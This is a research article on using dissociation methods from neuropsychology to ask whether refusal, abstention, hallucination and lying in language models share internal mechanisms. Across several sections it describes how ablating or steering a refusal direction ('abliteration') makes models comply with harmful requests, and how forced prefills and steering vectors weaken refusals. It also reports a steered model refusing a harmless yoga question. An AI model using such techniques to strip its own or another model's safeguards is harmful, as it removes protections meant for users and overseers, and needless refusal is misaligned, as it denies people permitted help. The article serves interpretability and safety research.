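# Do two model failures share a mechanism? Dissociation methods for refusal, honesty and hallucination

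## Lesions, interventions and the question of a common mechanism

Dissociation methods are used to infer how a system is organised from which of its abilities fail together and which can fail while others survive. Neuropsychologists developed these methods by studying people with brain damage. Researchers now apply similar reasoning to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They make an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's internal activity or weights, and see which behaviours change.

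An intervention often changes more than one behaviour. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, describe a case in Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. They took the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, and subtracted it while the model ran. At some layers, this made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. It also changed the model's answer to a harmless question about who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. Without the intervention, the model wrote in its reasoning that it recalled no such character, and its answer named nobody. With the intervention, it answered that the part was played by Emily Lacey, an actress who does not exist.

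The example of the invented actress is weak evidence on its own, but the same kind of intervention also changed how often the model declined questions across a test set about fictional people and things, and random vectors had no such effect. One possible explanation is that a single mechanism, meaning one set of internal parts and steps, handles declining in general, whether the reason is danger or ignorance. Another is that the subtraction disturbed two mechanisms at once. The answer matters in practice because, as Itai and colleagues warn, an attempt to make a model less hesitant could accidentally weaken its safety behaviour.

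### The behaviours

Refusal means declining a request as harmful or disallowed. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The literature often uses one word for both. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and gives three possible grounds for it: a defective query, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. Itai and colleagues follow that usage, so their "abstention rate" on harmful requests is a refusal rate by the definitions above.

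Refusal and abstention are easy to confuse in a model's output because models use similar stock phrases for both. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, scored an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". An apology for not knowing something would also count as a refusal under this test. They added a separate measure of harmful content, partly because string matching has such limits. Itai and colleagues used a second language model as judge, but it labelled only whether the first model had declined, not why.

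The wording of a response can also affect internal measurements. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), nearly all of one model's abstentions opened with a remark about its 2023 knowledge cutoff, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity turned out to be detecting that upcoming remark. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched the two kinds of prompt closely in topic and form. They found a large shared component, which at the last layer of one model favoured words like "sorry" and "regret". This could reflect a shared decision to decline or only shared phrasing.

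A hallucination is a fluent false answer that the model gives without anyone having prompted or trained it to deceive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to a student's guess in a hard exam: plausible, wrong, and offered in place of an admission of uncertainty. Lying needs something more. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define the two by probabilities:

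P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

They apply the second formula to questions the model can answer correctly, in a setting that gives it a reason to answer falsely, such as an instruction to lie or a sales target. "Intent" here is a property of the set-up. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that some definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive, and that nobody has clearly defined intention for a language model. The formulas also count every response other than a correct answer as untrue, including "I don't know" and gibberish. This is a problem for dissociation studies because intervened models produce more of both, so Huan and colleagues switched to a graded score for some experiments.

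Over-compliance is the broadest of these terms. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for satisfying a request in ways that compromise truth, safety or integrity. The paper counts hallucination as over-compliance, on the grounds that the model supplies the answer the user seems to expect. This definition includes a hypothesis about a common cause, which needs testing like any other.

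### The interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In Qwen3-4B the vector has 2,560 numbers and the stack 36 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream:

x_next = x + a + m

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m is the output of its feedforward part, whose units are called neurons. Because every part adds its output to what came before, a researcher can remove one contribution or add another and let the remaining layers run as usual.

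Many experiments start from a direction, a vector along which some property of the input or output varies. The commonest recipe is the difference of means:

r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The subtraction captures every average difference between the two groups of prompts, including unintended ones, so the choice of groups matters. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless instructions, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. Both call the result a refusal direction. Itai and colleagues built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the phrase that should make the model decline. Directions from these pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated collections of prompts.

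Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Afterwards r̂·x′ = 0 for every input, so the later layers can read nothing along r̂. Arditi and colleagues applied this at all layers and all token positions. Steering adds a fixed vector v with a chosen strength α:

x′ = x + αv

Steering with a negative α subtracts a fixed amount from the component along r̂, whereas ablation removes the component entirely. If the component is 10 on one prompt and 2 on another, ablation sets both to 0. Subtracting 16 units, the strength used in the Susie Trenton case, changes them to −6 and −14, values that the model may rarely or never produce on its own.

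Other interventions act on parts that the architecture supplies. A neuron has an activation z, which sets how much of a fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, and one can rescale it:

z′ = αz

Gao and colleagues identified neurons whose activity predicted false answers to trivia questions, fewer than one in a thousand of the total, and multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3. As α rose, the models generally accepted more false premises and complied with more harmful instructions, so this is a second case in which one intervention changed several behaviours. For attention heads, researchers usually set the output to zero and let the rest of the model run, which Huan and colleagues write as do(act(u) = 0) for a unit u.

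Zero is not a neutral value, though. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating claims about model components, points out that later layers may react to how unusual a zero vector is as well as to the missing information. It describes two alternatives, replacing the unit's output with its average output or with its output on an unrelated input.

Sparse autoencoders supply units of another kind. These are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

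x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dₖ is a learned direction, called a feature, and fₖ is its strength on the current input. The term b is a constant. For any one input, nearly all the fₖ are zero. Deleting a feature means subtracting fₖdₖ. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such features to look for a core shared by different categories of refusal.

### Association and dissociation

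In an association, one lesion or intervention changes two behaviours. The Qwen3-4B result is an association between refusing and abstaining. In a single dissociation, a lesion or intervention changes one behaviour and leaves another intact. Itai and colleagues also found a single dissociation, in which intervening on the direction for ambiguous questions changed how often the model declined questions beyond its knowledge but not how it handled harmful requests. A double dissociation requires two different lesions or interventions, each changing the behaviour that the other leaves intact. Itai and colleagues' data contain no double dissociation, because intervening on the harm direction also changed the other two kinds of declining.

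Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation in 1955, while asking whether the temporal lobes serve vision specifically. Damage there impairs visual discrimination. Teuber argued that showing the same damage spares discrimination by touch would not settle the question, because both abilities might depend on the region and vision might be more vulnerable. Later writers call a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact. Teuber's remedy, as Davies (2010) restates it in *Double Dissociation*, is to find one patient who performs normally on one task, such as touch, and poorly on another, such as vision, and a second patient, with a lesion at a different site, who shows the reverse. Teuber wrote of "conclusive proof", but Davies thinks that too strong and treats a double dissociation as evidence that can favour one theory over another without excluding every rival.

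The textbook example comes from two patients with memory disorders. One, known as HM, had intractable seizures, and a surgeon had removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, by Scoville and Milner, reports that the removal extended about 8 cm back from the tips of the lobes and probably included the front two-thirds of the hippocampus. HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards on a test of short-term memory called digit span. The other patient, KF, had damage to the left parietal lobe after a head injury. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned new pairs of words at a normal rate.

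HM's case alone did little to change the theory of memory. As Davies recounts, the dominant model of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. HM fitted this model well because he had lost whatever long-term memory needs besides short-term memory. KF did not fit it, because the model implied that his ruined short-term memory should have ruined his long-term learning too. The psychologist Tim Shallice called KF's case theoretically impossible when he first heard of it. KF's case then moved opinion towards a model with a separate route into long-term memory.

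The double dissociation between short-term and long-term memory is less clear-cut today than in the textbooks. *A cognitive nose?*, a review of research on memory for smells, cites recent findings of some short-term impairment after medial temporal damage, though it is milder than the long-term loss. Sceptics have also objected that patients like KF are rare and may have subtle language problems that earlier testers missed. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) respond in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* by describing nine patients who had short spans for digits, letters and words but normal perception, comprehension and production of words. The basic contrast has held up, but "spared" memory now means memory that is much less impaired, not necessarily intact.

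### What removal and stimulation test

Ablating part of a model, like lesioning a brain, tests whether that part is necessary for a behaviour. Steering is comparable to stimulating brain tissue electrically, and it tests whether activating the part is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues did both in 13 open chat models. Ablating the refusal direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

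An ablation can show necessity only for the prompts and the kind of ablation tested, and a failure to find it may only mean that another part of the model compensated. Showing sufficiency means showing that an intervention can produce the behaviour, which leaves open whether the undisturbed model ever produces it the same way. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons in three models, selected by the measure Gao and colleagues used, changed the rate of hallucination by only 0.0019, a difference well within chance. Amplifying such neurons can apparently promote over-compliance even though hallucination does not depend on them. Similarly, subtracting 16 units in the Susie Trenton case is steering, so it cannot show that abstention needs the harm direction.

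The analogy with brain damage is imperfect. Davies observes that patients often work around a deficit or relearn a task by other means, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Neuroscience Lens* that a lesioned brain cannot adapt to its loss. It is safer to say that a patient may have had months to adjust before testing, while an ablated model has had no time. Models are better subjects in one respect, because a researcher can apply both interventions to the same network and undo each of them afterwards. Comparing HM with KF requires assuming that their memories had the same structure before the damage.

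### Same location, same component, same computation

The claim that two failures share a mechanism can be about location, components or computation. Evidence for one version of the claim does not support the others.

The claim about location is the weakest. Two unrelated functions can sit so close together in the brain that a single injury nearly always destroys both. Likewise, layer 19 of Qwen3-4B is a good place to alter both refusal and abstention, but this is little evidence by itself that they share a mechanism, since a space of 2,560 dimensions has room for a great many directions. Different locations are also weak evidence of different computations. Shallice describes two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field, one at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and the other at 15. They form a double dissociation, yet the damaged cells do the same kind of work on different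 parts of the scene.

A claim about components is that both behaviours use the same functional part, which may be an attention head, a set of neurons, a direction or, in a patient, a module of the mind. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) makes such a claim, reporting a notable overlap between the attention heads most involved in hallucination and those most involved in refusal. But one head can pass on different information for different prompts, and some components serve nearly every behaviour. *The Neuroscience Lens* gives the example of a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, even though it isn't part of any particular manufacturing process.

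A claim about computation is that the part performs the same operation in both cases. For the model that invented an actress, this would mean that a signal of danger and a signal of ignorance feed into one step, which turns either into a decision not to answer.

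## Why one intervention can change two behaviours without a shared mechanism

Neuropsychologists have long distrusted associations between lost abilities, because one injury can destroy two separate components that lie side by side. The psychologist Max Coltheart, whom Davies quotes, called an association of this kind "uninteresting to cognitive psychology", because it reflects the layout of the brain and does not show how the mind works. More patients do not necessarily help, since nearly all of them can have the same layout. One patient who has lost only one of the abilities can then be stronger evidence than a hundred who have lost both.

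An intervention on a language model can change two behaviours that have no common mechanism. It may affect overlapping directions or correlated neurons. One behaviour may influence the other, or the two may share only an output stage. The intervention may damage the model's general abilities, or the scorer may count a single change as a change in both behaviours. To tell these cases apart, researchers can repeat the intervention, changing one detail.

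### Overlapping directions and correlated neurons

Suppose that behaviours A and B depend on two directions, the unit vectors a and b. Later layers read how far the activation x extends along each, and a behaviour occurs when its readout is at least 2.5. On one prompt a·x = 4 and b·x = 3, so both behaviours occur. The directions have a cosine of 0.5 (a·b = 0.5), which means that they lie 60 degrees apart. Ablating a subtracts 4a from x, and this also lowers the readout for B:

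b·x′ = b·x − (a·b)(a·x) = 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1

The readouts are now 0 and 1, so both behaviours disappear, although no part of the network computes both.

Ablating only the part of each direction that the other does not share exposes the overlap. The part of b orthogonal to a is b − 0.5a. Rescaling it to unit length and ablating it leaves A's readout at 4 and lowers B's to 2. The part of a orthogonal to b is a − 0.5b. Ablating it in the same way lowers A's readout to 1.5 and leaves B's at 3.

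| Ablated direction | Readout for A | Readout for B | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | A and B |
| a | 0 | 1 | neither |
| b | 2.5 | 0 | A, only just |
| part of b orthogonal to a | 4 | 2 | A |
| part of a orthogonal to b | 1.5 | 3 | B |

The association has become a double dissociation. If A and B had read from the same direction, there would have been no orthogonal part to ablate.

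The table also shows that overlap can be asymmetric. Ablating a abolishes both behaviours, but ablating b abolishes only B and leaves A exactly at its threshold. This asymmetry could explain the single dissociation that Itai and colleagues found, in which the direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention but not refusal. That direction has a cosine of 0.16 with the knowledge direction and 0.09 with the harm direction.

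Overlap between the directions might also explain the invented actress. The most effective knowledge direction (from layer 19) and harm direction (from layer 17) have a cosine similarity of 0.19, whereas two random vectors in 2,560 dimensions typically have one of about 1/√2,560, or 0.02, in magnitude. If the knowledge and harm directions within layer 19 are equally similar, subtracting 16 units along the harm direction also subtracts about 3 units along the knowledge direction. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects even at low strengths, so 3 units may be enough. One could test this by subtracting 3 units along the knowledge direction alone, and separately subtracting 16 units along the part of the harm direction orthogonal to it. If only the first subtraction produced an invented actress, overlap would be a sufficient explanation.

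Researchers can also build overlap into a direction through their choice of prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that ablating a direction computed from a mixture of 11 sets of refusal prompts suppressed refusal broadly. With only two kinds of refusal, averaging alone could produce this result. If their unit directions u and v were orthogonal, the averaged direction (u + v)/√2 would have a cosine of 0.71 with each, and ablating it would halve the readout on a prompt that activates only u. With 11 orthogonal directions, however, the readout would fall by only one eleventh. Averaging therefore explains the broad suppression poorly, and the paper's conclusion that the different refusals share a substantial component survives this objection. The refusals do not share everything, since ablating the direction computed from safety refusals alone left refusal rates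 of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on other kinds of request, such as incomplete ones.

Overlap in real models is harder to remove than in the worked case. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, using vectors not built from refusals. Many of the vectors changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, including requests worded to get past a refusal. For one such wording, the cosine between a vector and the model's refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the effect in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest. Models complied more when the vector pointed against the refusal direction and less when it pointed along it.

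Li and colleagues then removed from each vector its component along the refusal direction. This reduced the side effect by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, though it should have nearly vanished if overlap with that direction were the whole cause. So the cosine predicts the side effect well, but most of the effect does not come from the component that the cosine measures. They suggest that refusal may depend on further directions that the vectors also overlap, or that later layers may turn an orthogonal shift back into one along the refusal direction.

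Because later layers are nonlinear, ablating one direction can change how they respond to another direction orthogonal to it. Suppose a neuron in a later layer reads two orthogonal directions, a and c, and has the activation max(0, a·x + c·x − 5). If a·x is 4 and c·x is 3, the activation is 2. Ablating either direction leaves the readout along the other unchanged but reduces the activation to 0, so a behaviour that depends on this neuron will change in both cases. Orthogonality at one layer therefore guarantees independence only for components that read the two directions from that layer directly and separately.

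*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) avoids this problem by working from the model's output. It adjusts a steering vector to keep the intended effect, while penalising any fall in the probability of refusing harmful requests and limiting refusals of harmless ones. Success shows that the two behaviours can be set independently. It is weaker evidence that the original vector disturbed two separate mechanisms, because the adjusted vector may contain a new component that increases refusal and offsets the drop the original vector caused. According to the paper, the penalty can raise refusal above its original level.

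Changing a group of neurons can also affect two behaviours through different neurons. If researchers select neurons because their activity predicts false answers, as Gao and colleagues did, some may produce false answers while others are active on the same prompts but affect something else. Amplifying the whole group would then change both behaviours. To separate the effects, researchers can split the group and intervene on each part. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* reports that tuning a model for truthfulness lowered the activation of the attention heads most involved in refusal, some of which were also among those most involved in hallucination. Tuning changes many heads at once, so it cannot show whether the heads in both groups cause both effects. Testing this would also require intervening on subsets of the heads separately.

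### One behaviour feeding another

Two behaviours can change together because one is a consequence of the other. Itai and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Lindsey and colleagues, who found a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default. Features that indicate a familiar person or thing suppress the circuit, and the model answers. When these features fire by mistake, the model answers a question about something it does not know, and hallucinates. Strengthening the features would lower abstention and raise hallucination, but this account does not require a dedicated mechanism for hallucinating, because the false answer results from the failure to abstain.

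We can test for such a chain by holding the first behaviour fixed and checking whether the second still changes. Here, this means making the model attempt every question, with and without the intervention, and comparing the error rates. Comparing error rates only on the questions the model chose to attempt is not enough, because the intervention changes which questions it attempts. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) gives an example of how much this selection can matter. On one factual task in the HalluLens benchmark, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers, but it declined 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

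If B depends on A, intervening on A's mechanism should change both, while intervening further down the chain should change only B. This asymmetry suggests that B depends on A but does not establish it, because overlapping directions with unequal readouts can produce the same pattern, as the table shows. A more informative test is to intervene on A while holding the components that carry its influence to B at their normal activations. If B still changes, the influence must have another path.

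A model can also have a signal without showing the behaviour that normally follows from it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* examines mathematical and coding problems designed to be impossible. In models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated these from answerable problems before the model wrote anything, yet models still tried to solve impossible ones. Steering along this direction changed how often they acknowledged the impossibility, while steering along random directions did not. The direction is nearly orthogonal to the one for safety refusals. Recognising an impossible question is therefore a separate step from declining it, and intervening on either step could change the abstention rate.

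### A shared output stage

Two behaviours may also have separate causes and share only the steps that produce a response. A person with weak speech muscles will do badly at both naming pictures and reading aloud. Written answers would show that the person can still recognise the pictures and read.

Son and colleagues propose that a shared component first commits the model to declining, whether for safety or for lack of knowledge, and that later layers then specify the reason. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of declining were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. The signals that distinguish them diverged sharply only in the final layers. Because the similarity peaks so early, the last layer's vocabulary probably doesn't account for all of it, although a model can also represent wording well before writing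 it.

The paper also reports that each unit direction has a component of length 0.92 to 0.95 along their common axis and a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. These figures follow from the cosine, so they are not additional evidence. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the shared component has length √((1 + c)/2) and the remainder has length √((1 − c)/2), which gives 0.92 and 0.39 for c = 0.70.

If two behaviours share a commitment to decline, they share a component, but they may not share the earlier steps, in which the model detects that a request is dangerous or that it lacks an answer. A test should therefore reach those steps without going through the shared response, for instance by asking the model to judge a request instead of carrying it out. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports such a test on the model OLMo. Ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal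 rate on one set of requests from 0.25 to 0, while the model's score on moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The ablation evidently disabled a response and left the moral evaluation intact. The refusal direction also overlapped little with the subspace that represents moral categories, which contained only a tenth of the direction's length.

### General damage

Any large enough lesion may impair many abilities at once. In the 1930s the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats lost the ability to distinguish brightness only after injury to the visual area of the cortex, but lost a maze habit after injury to any area of equal size. According to Davies, Teuber concluded that a lesion might have a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general one, which depends on its size. Lashley's comparison of equal lesions in different places is the precursor of the matched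 random control, in which researchers apply the same kind and size of intervention to randomly chosen units or directions. If the random interventions change both behaviours as much as the chosen one does, general damage probably explains why the behaviours changed together.

Ablating one random direction may remove much less of an activation than ablating a refusal direction, which makes the refusal direction look more special than it is. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, an activation's component along a random unit vector is typically about 2% of the activation's length, while its component along a refusal direction may be many times larger. Steering with vectors of equal length avoids this mismatch.

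Even a well-matched random control cannot detect overlap between two directions, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to both. Random vectors had no effect in Qwen3-4B, so general damage is unlikely to explain the invented actress. But this result does not show whether the harm and knowledge directions overlap.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, show how much a random control can change the reading of a result. They made ten models begin their answers to harmful requests with words that committed them to comply. Afterwards they asked each model whether it had meant to say that. Their measure is a difference in how often the model claims to have meant its answer:

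recognition gap = P(claims intent | ordinary answer) − P(claims intent | forced beginning)

A large gap means the model distinguishes its own answers from forced ones. When Nguyen and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from the weights of models, the gap fell to within 6 percentage points of zero in all six. On its own, this would suggest that refusing and recognising a forced answer share a mechanism.

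They then ablated ten random directions from each model. In all four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, ablating random directions also closed part of the gap. In Qwen3-14B, a random direction closed it about as much as the refusal direction did, so this result doesn't support a mechanism specific to refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, ablating the refusal direction left a smaller gap than ablating any of the ten random directions. The contrast was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating random directions left an average gap of 17.6 points, close to the original, while ablating the refusal direction left 2.4. General damage to the model cannot easily explain this last result, but overlap or a chain of effects still could.

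The Gemma-3-12B result is also ambiguous, even though it passed the random control. The researchers looked for a refusal direction whose removal would change harmless output very little, but found none within their limit for this model. Their ablation therefore removed a good deal of ordinary behaviour along with refusal. Removing a direction can do more damage than removing a random one simply because it carries more of the information the model uses, whatever that information is about.

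A test of general ability cannot replace the control, because an intervention can disturb a more delicate behaviour while barely changing the test score. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the original after every ablation, including the random ones that shrank the recognition gap.

This matters for interpreting off-target effects, which are changes in behaviours that the intervention was not meant to affect. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for them in models modified by abliteration, a popular technique that permanently removes the refusal direction. He had the original and modified versions of one Gemma model and one Qwen model predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, which gave 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused the task, so the modification had no refusals to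 remove.

Both modified models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. If one inhibiting mechanism produced both refusal and caution, removing it should have raised confidence in both models. The opposite changes are evidence against such a link holding across model families. They do not show whether Qwen's confidence rose because it lost refusal or because the modification disturbed the model more generally.

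A loss of basic competence is not a good explanation for the rise in optimism in Qwen, because the modified model followed the formatting instructions as well as the original did. But the MMLU result above shows that such a check can rule out very little. The study compared the original models only with versions lacking the refusal direction, not with versions that had a random direction removed. Without that control, it shows that this modification increased optimism in two models, but not that the increase came specifically from removing refusal.

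Separately published models may also differ in more than the intervention, and a researcher could mistake the extra difference for an off-target effect. Fafuła found that the modified Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed by different methods, and its main finding did not hold in the clean comparison.

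### One change counted twice

The way researchers score answers can by itself create an association between two behaviours. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives "I don't know" responses the same label as hallucinations, because its aim is to find correct answers. This did little harm in that study, since only a small proportion of responses contained a phrase typical of declining, but the label would mislead in an intervention study. If an intervention changes a model's responses from 70 correct answers, 20 false ones and 10 admissions of ignorance to 60, 20 and 20, abstentions rise from 10 to 20 and "hallucinations" from 30 to 40, even though the number of false answers stays the same.

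General damage to the model can also change the scores. Because Itai and colleagues scored only whether the model abstained, a response that collapsed into repeated words lowered the abstention rate just as an invented answer did. They marked conditions in which more than 10% of responses collapsed, and excluded the early layers, where collapse was frequent, from their analysis.

A refusal score can also fail to distinguish full compliance from a politer way of declining. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B-IT on 20 harmful prompts, all of which the model formally refused at first. After one ablation at layer 31, a judging model classified 15 responses as formal refusals, 3 as deflections and 2 as neither. Refusals therefore fell by a quarter if only formal ones count, but by a tenth if deflections count too. The exact proportions mean little with so few prompts,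 but the two scores clearly measure different things.

A response's opening words are also an unreliable guide to whether the model declines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that an intervention made Qwen3-1.7B begin every response with a typical opening for declining, but only about a third of those responses went on to decline. The rest gave an answer instead. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) scores responses to harmless prompts by searching for refusal phrases, but uses a stricter judging model for harmful prompts, because a response without such phrases may still be safe. Each method is sensible for its own set of prompts, but part of any difference in effect size between the two sets may come from the scorers.

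Difference scores also hide which of the underlying rates changed. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the recognition gap fell to zero in all six models, but through at least three different effects. Four models labelled more of the forced answers as their own. In Qwen3-32B, the gap closed mainly because the model labelled fewer of its ordinary answers as its own. Gemma-3-12B labelled fewer answers of both kinds as its own, with a larger drop for ordinary answers.

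Two measures of the same trait may even imply opposite changes in it. Fafuła asked each model for a sentence of self-criticism and counted the words that expressed uncertainty. In Gemma these fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words, which suggests less doubt, but its stated confidence also fell, which suggests slightly more. To expose such problems, a scorer should put every response into exactly one category, such as correct, false, declined as harmful, declined for lack of knowledge, or incoherent. Researchers should then report how all the counts change.

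### When removal adds something

Inferences from damage usually rest on an assumption called subtractivity. Davies quotes Coltheart's statement that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". The undamaged components should keep working as before, as far as the loss allows. Davies points out that patients' workarounds do not necessarily violate the assumption, because they may only use intact components in new ways.

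Ablating part of a model leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but the other parts can contribute quite differently once their input changes. Sometimes they compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair can hide a shared component, because a behaviour that normally depends on the ablated part may survive. Changed contributions can also create an association between two behaviours. Suppose component C promotes behaviour A, and another component opposes A and promotes B whenever C is weak. Ablating C would then reduce A and increase B, although C plays no direct part in producing B.

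Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair is present before any damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured what later parts contributed to the correct verdict. For most parts, the contribution E followed a straight line:

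E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is +1 in the undisturbed model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it takes the opposite statement's value. The term "own" is the part's baseline contribution, and γ is the slope. A part with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the signal less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later parts tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 had a positive slope, and 13 showed no reliable slope. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight went from lowering the score for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. A backup that switches on only after damage would have shown a flat line followed by a jump.

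Released opposition may not be the whole explanation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten attention heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small model. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, much as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, while a set of backup heads contributed more. When the researchers cut only the direct connection from those ten heads to the backup heads, the backup heads hardly responded, so their response to the full ablation must depend on something besides that connection. Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on one true-or-false task and on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, so it may not cover every kind of repair.

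Whichever account is right, researchers can test whether self-repair explains an association by ablating C again while holding the suspected counterweight or backup at its normal activation. If B no longer changes, the association came from the network's response to the loss of C.

Ablation can also add something by producing an activation unlike those the model met in training. Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for how far an ablation moves the signal:

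λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The value after ablation is v, m is the midpoint between the component's values on two contrasting prompts, and Δ is the other prompt's value minus the value on the prompt being tested. The experiments concern individual neurons and similar units, but the arithmetic applies to any direction. Suppose the component along a refusal direction is 10 on a harmful prompt and 2 on a matching harmless one. Then m = 6 and Δ = −8, and ablating the direction, which sets v to 0, gives λ = −1.5, already past the value for the harmless prompt. If the harmless prompt had a component of 8, the same ablation would give λ = −9. The same intervention is therefore much stronger for the second pair, relative to the difference between its prompts.

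Ahmad and colleagues found that the effects were linear only for λ between −1 and +1 and levelled off outside that range. A change in a second behaviour may therefore be a reaction to an extreme value. One can check this by replacing the component with its average on harmless prompts. If refusal still falls but the second behaviour no longer changes, the extreme value is the more likely cause of the association.

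## How unequal task difficulty imitates separate mechanisms

An intervention may change one behaviour and spare another only because the spared behaviour is harder to disrupt, not because the two have separate mechanisms. Tim Shallice, whom Davies quotes, gave the example in 1988 of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This dissociation is a resource artefact. It arises because rare words are more demanding, so it is no reason to believe that common and rare words are read by separate systems.

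Unequal difficulty could also explain the single dissociation that Itai and colleagues found, in which the direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention but not refusal. If the harmful requests were blatant and the unanswerable questions borderline, a small disturbance to a shared mechanism would change only the model's response to the questions.

### Opposite dissociations from one resource

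A resource is whatever a component supplies to the tasks that use it, in an amount R between 0 and 1. Damage to the component lowers R. A performance-resource curve gives the score on a task for each value of R. Shallice's argument assumes only that the score never rises as R falls. Each task's curve can otherwise have any shape.

Two tasks that depend on the same quantity, R, can show dissociations in opposite directions. Suppose the score on Task I stays at 100 until R falls to 0.5, then drops linearly to 0 at R = 0.3, while the score on Task II is always 100R. An intervention that lowers R to 0.6 leaves Task I at 100 and Task II at 60. Another that lowers R to 0.3 leaves Task I at 0 and Task II at 30.

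| Intervention | R | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A (mild) | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| B (severe) | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |

Intervention A spares Task I and impairs Task II, while Intervention B abolishes Task I but leaves some of Task II. The interventions differ only in how much of a single resource they remove, as indicated by higher scores on both tasks after A than after B. The results still look like a double dissociation.

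Davies separates two patterns that people often run together under the name of double dissociation. Restated for interventions on a model, they are:

- DD1: after intervention A, the model does significantly better on Task I than on Task II, and after intervention B it does significantly better on Task II than on Task I.
- DD2: on Task I, the model does significantly better after A than after B, and on Task II it does significantly better after B than after A.

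The scores in the table fit DD1 but not DD2, and no single resource can produce DD2. If the score on Task I is higher after A than after B, then A must have left more of the resource, because scores never rise as the resource falls. The score on Task II must then be at least as high after A as after B, which contradicts the second half of DD2. DD1 leads to no such contradiction because it compares points on two different curves, and the assumption doesn't restrict how one task's curve relates to the other's. A double dissociation that meets both conditions is called a crossover.

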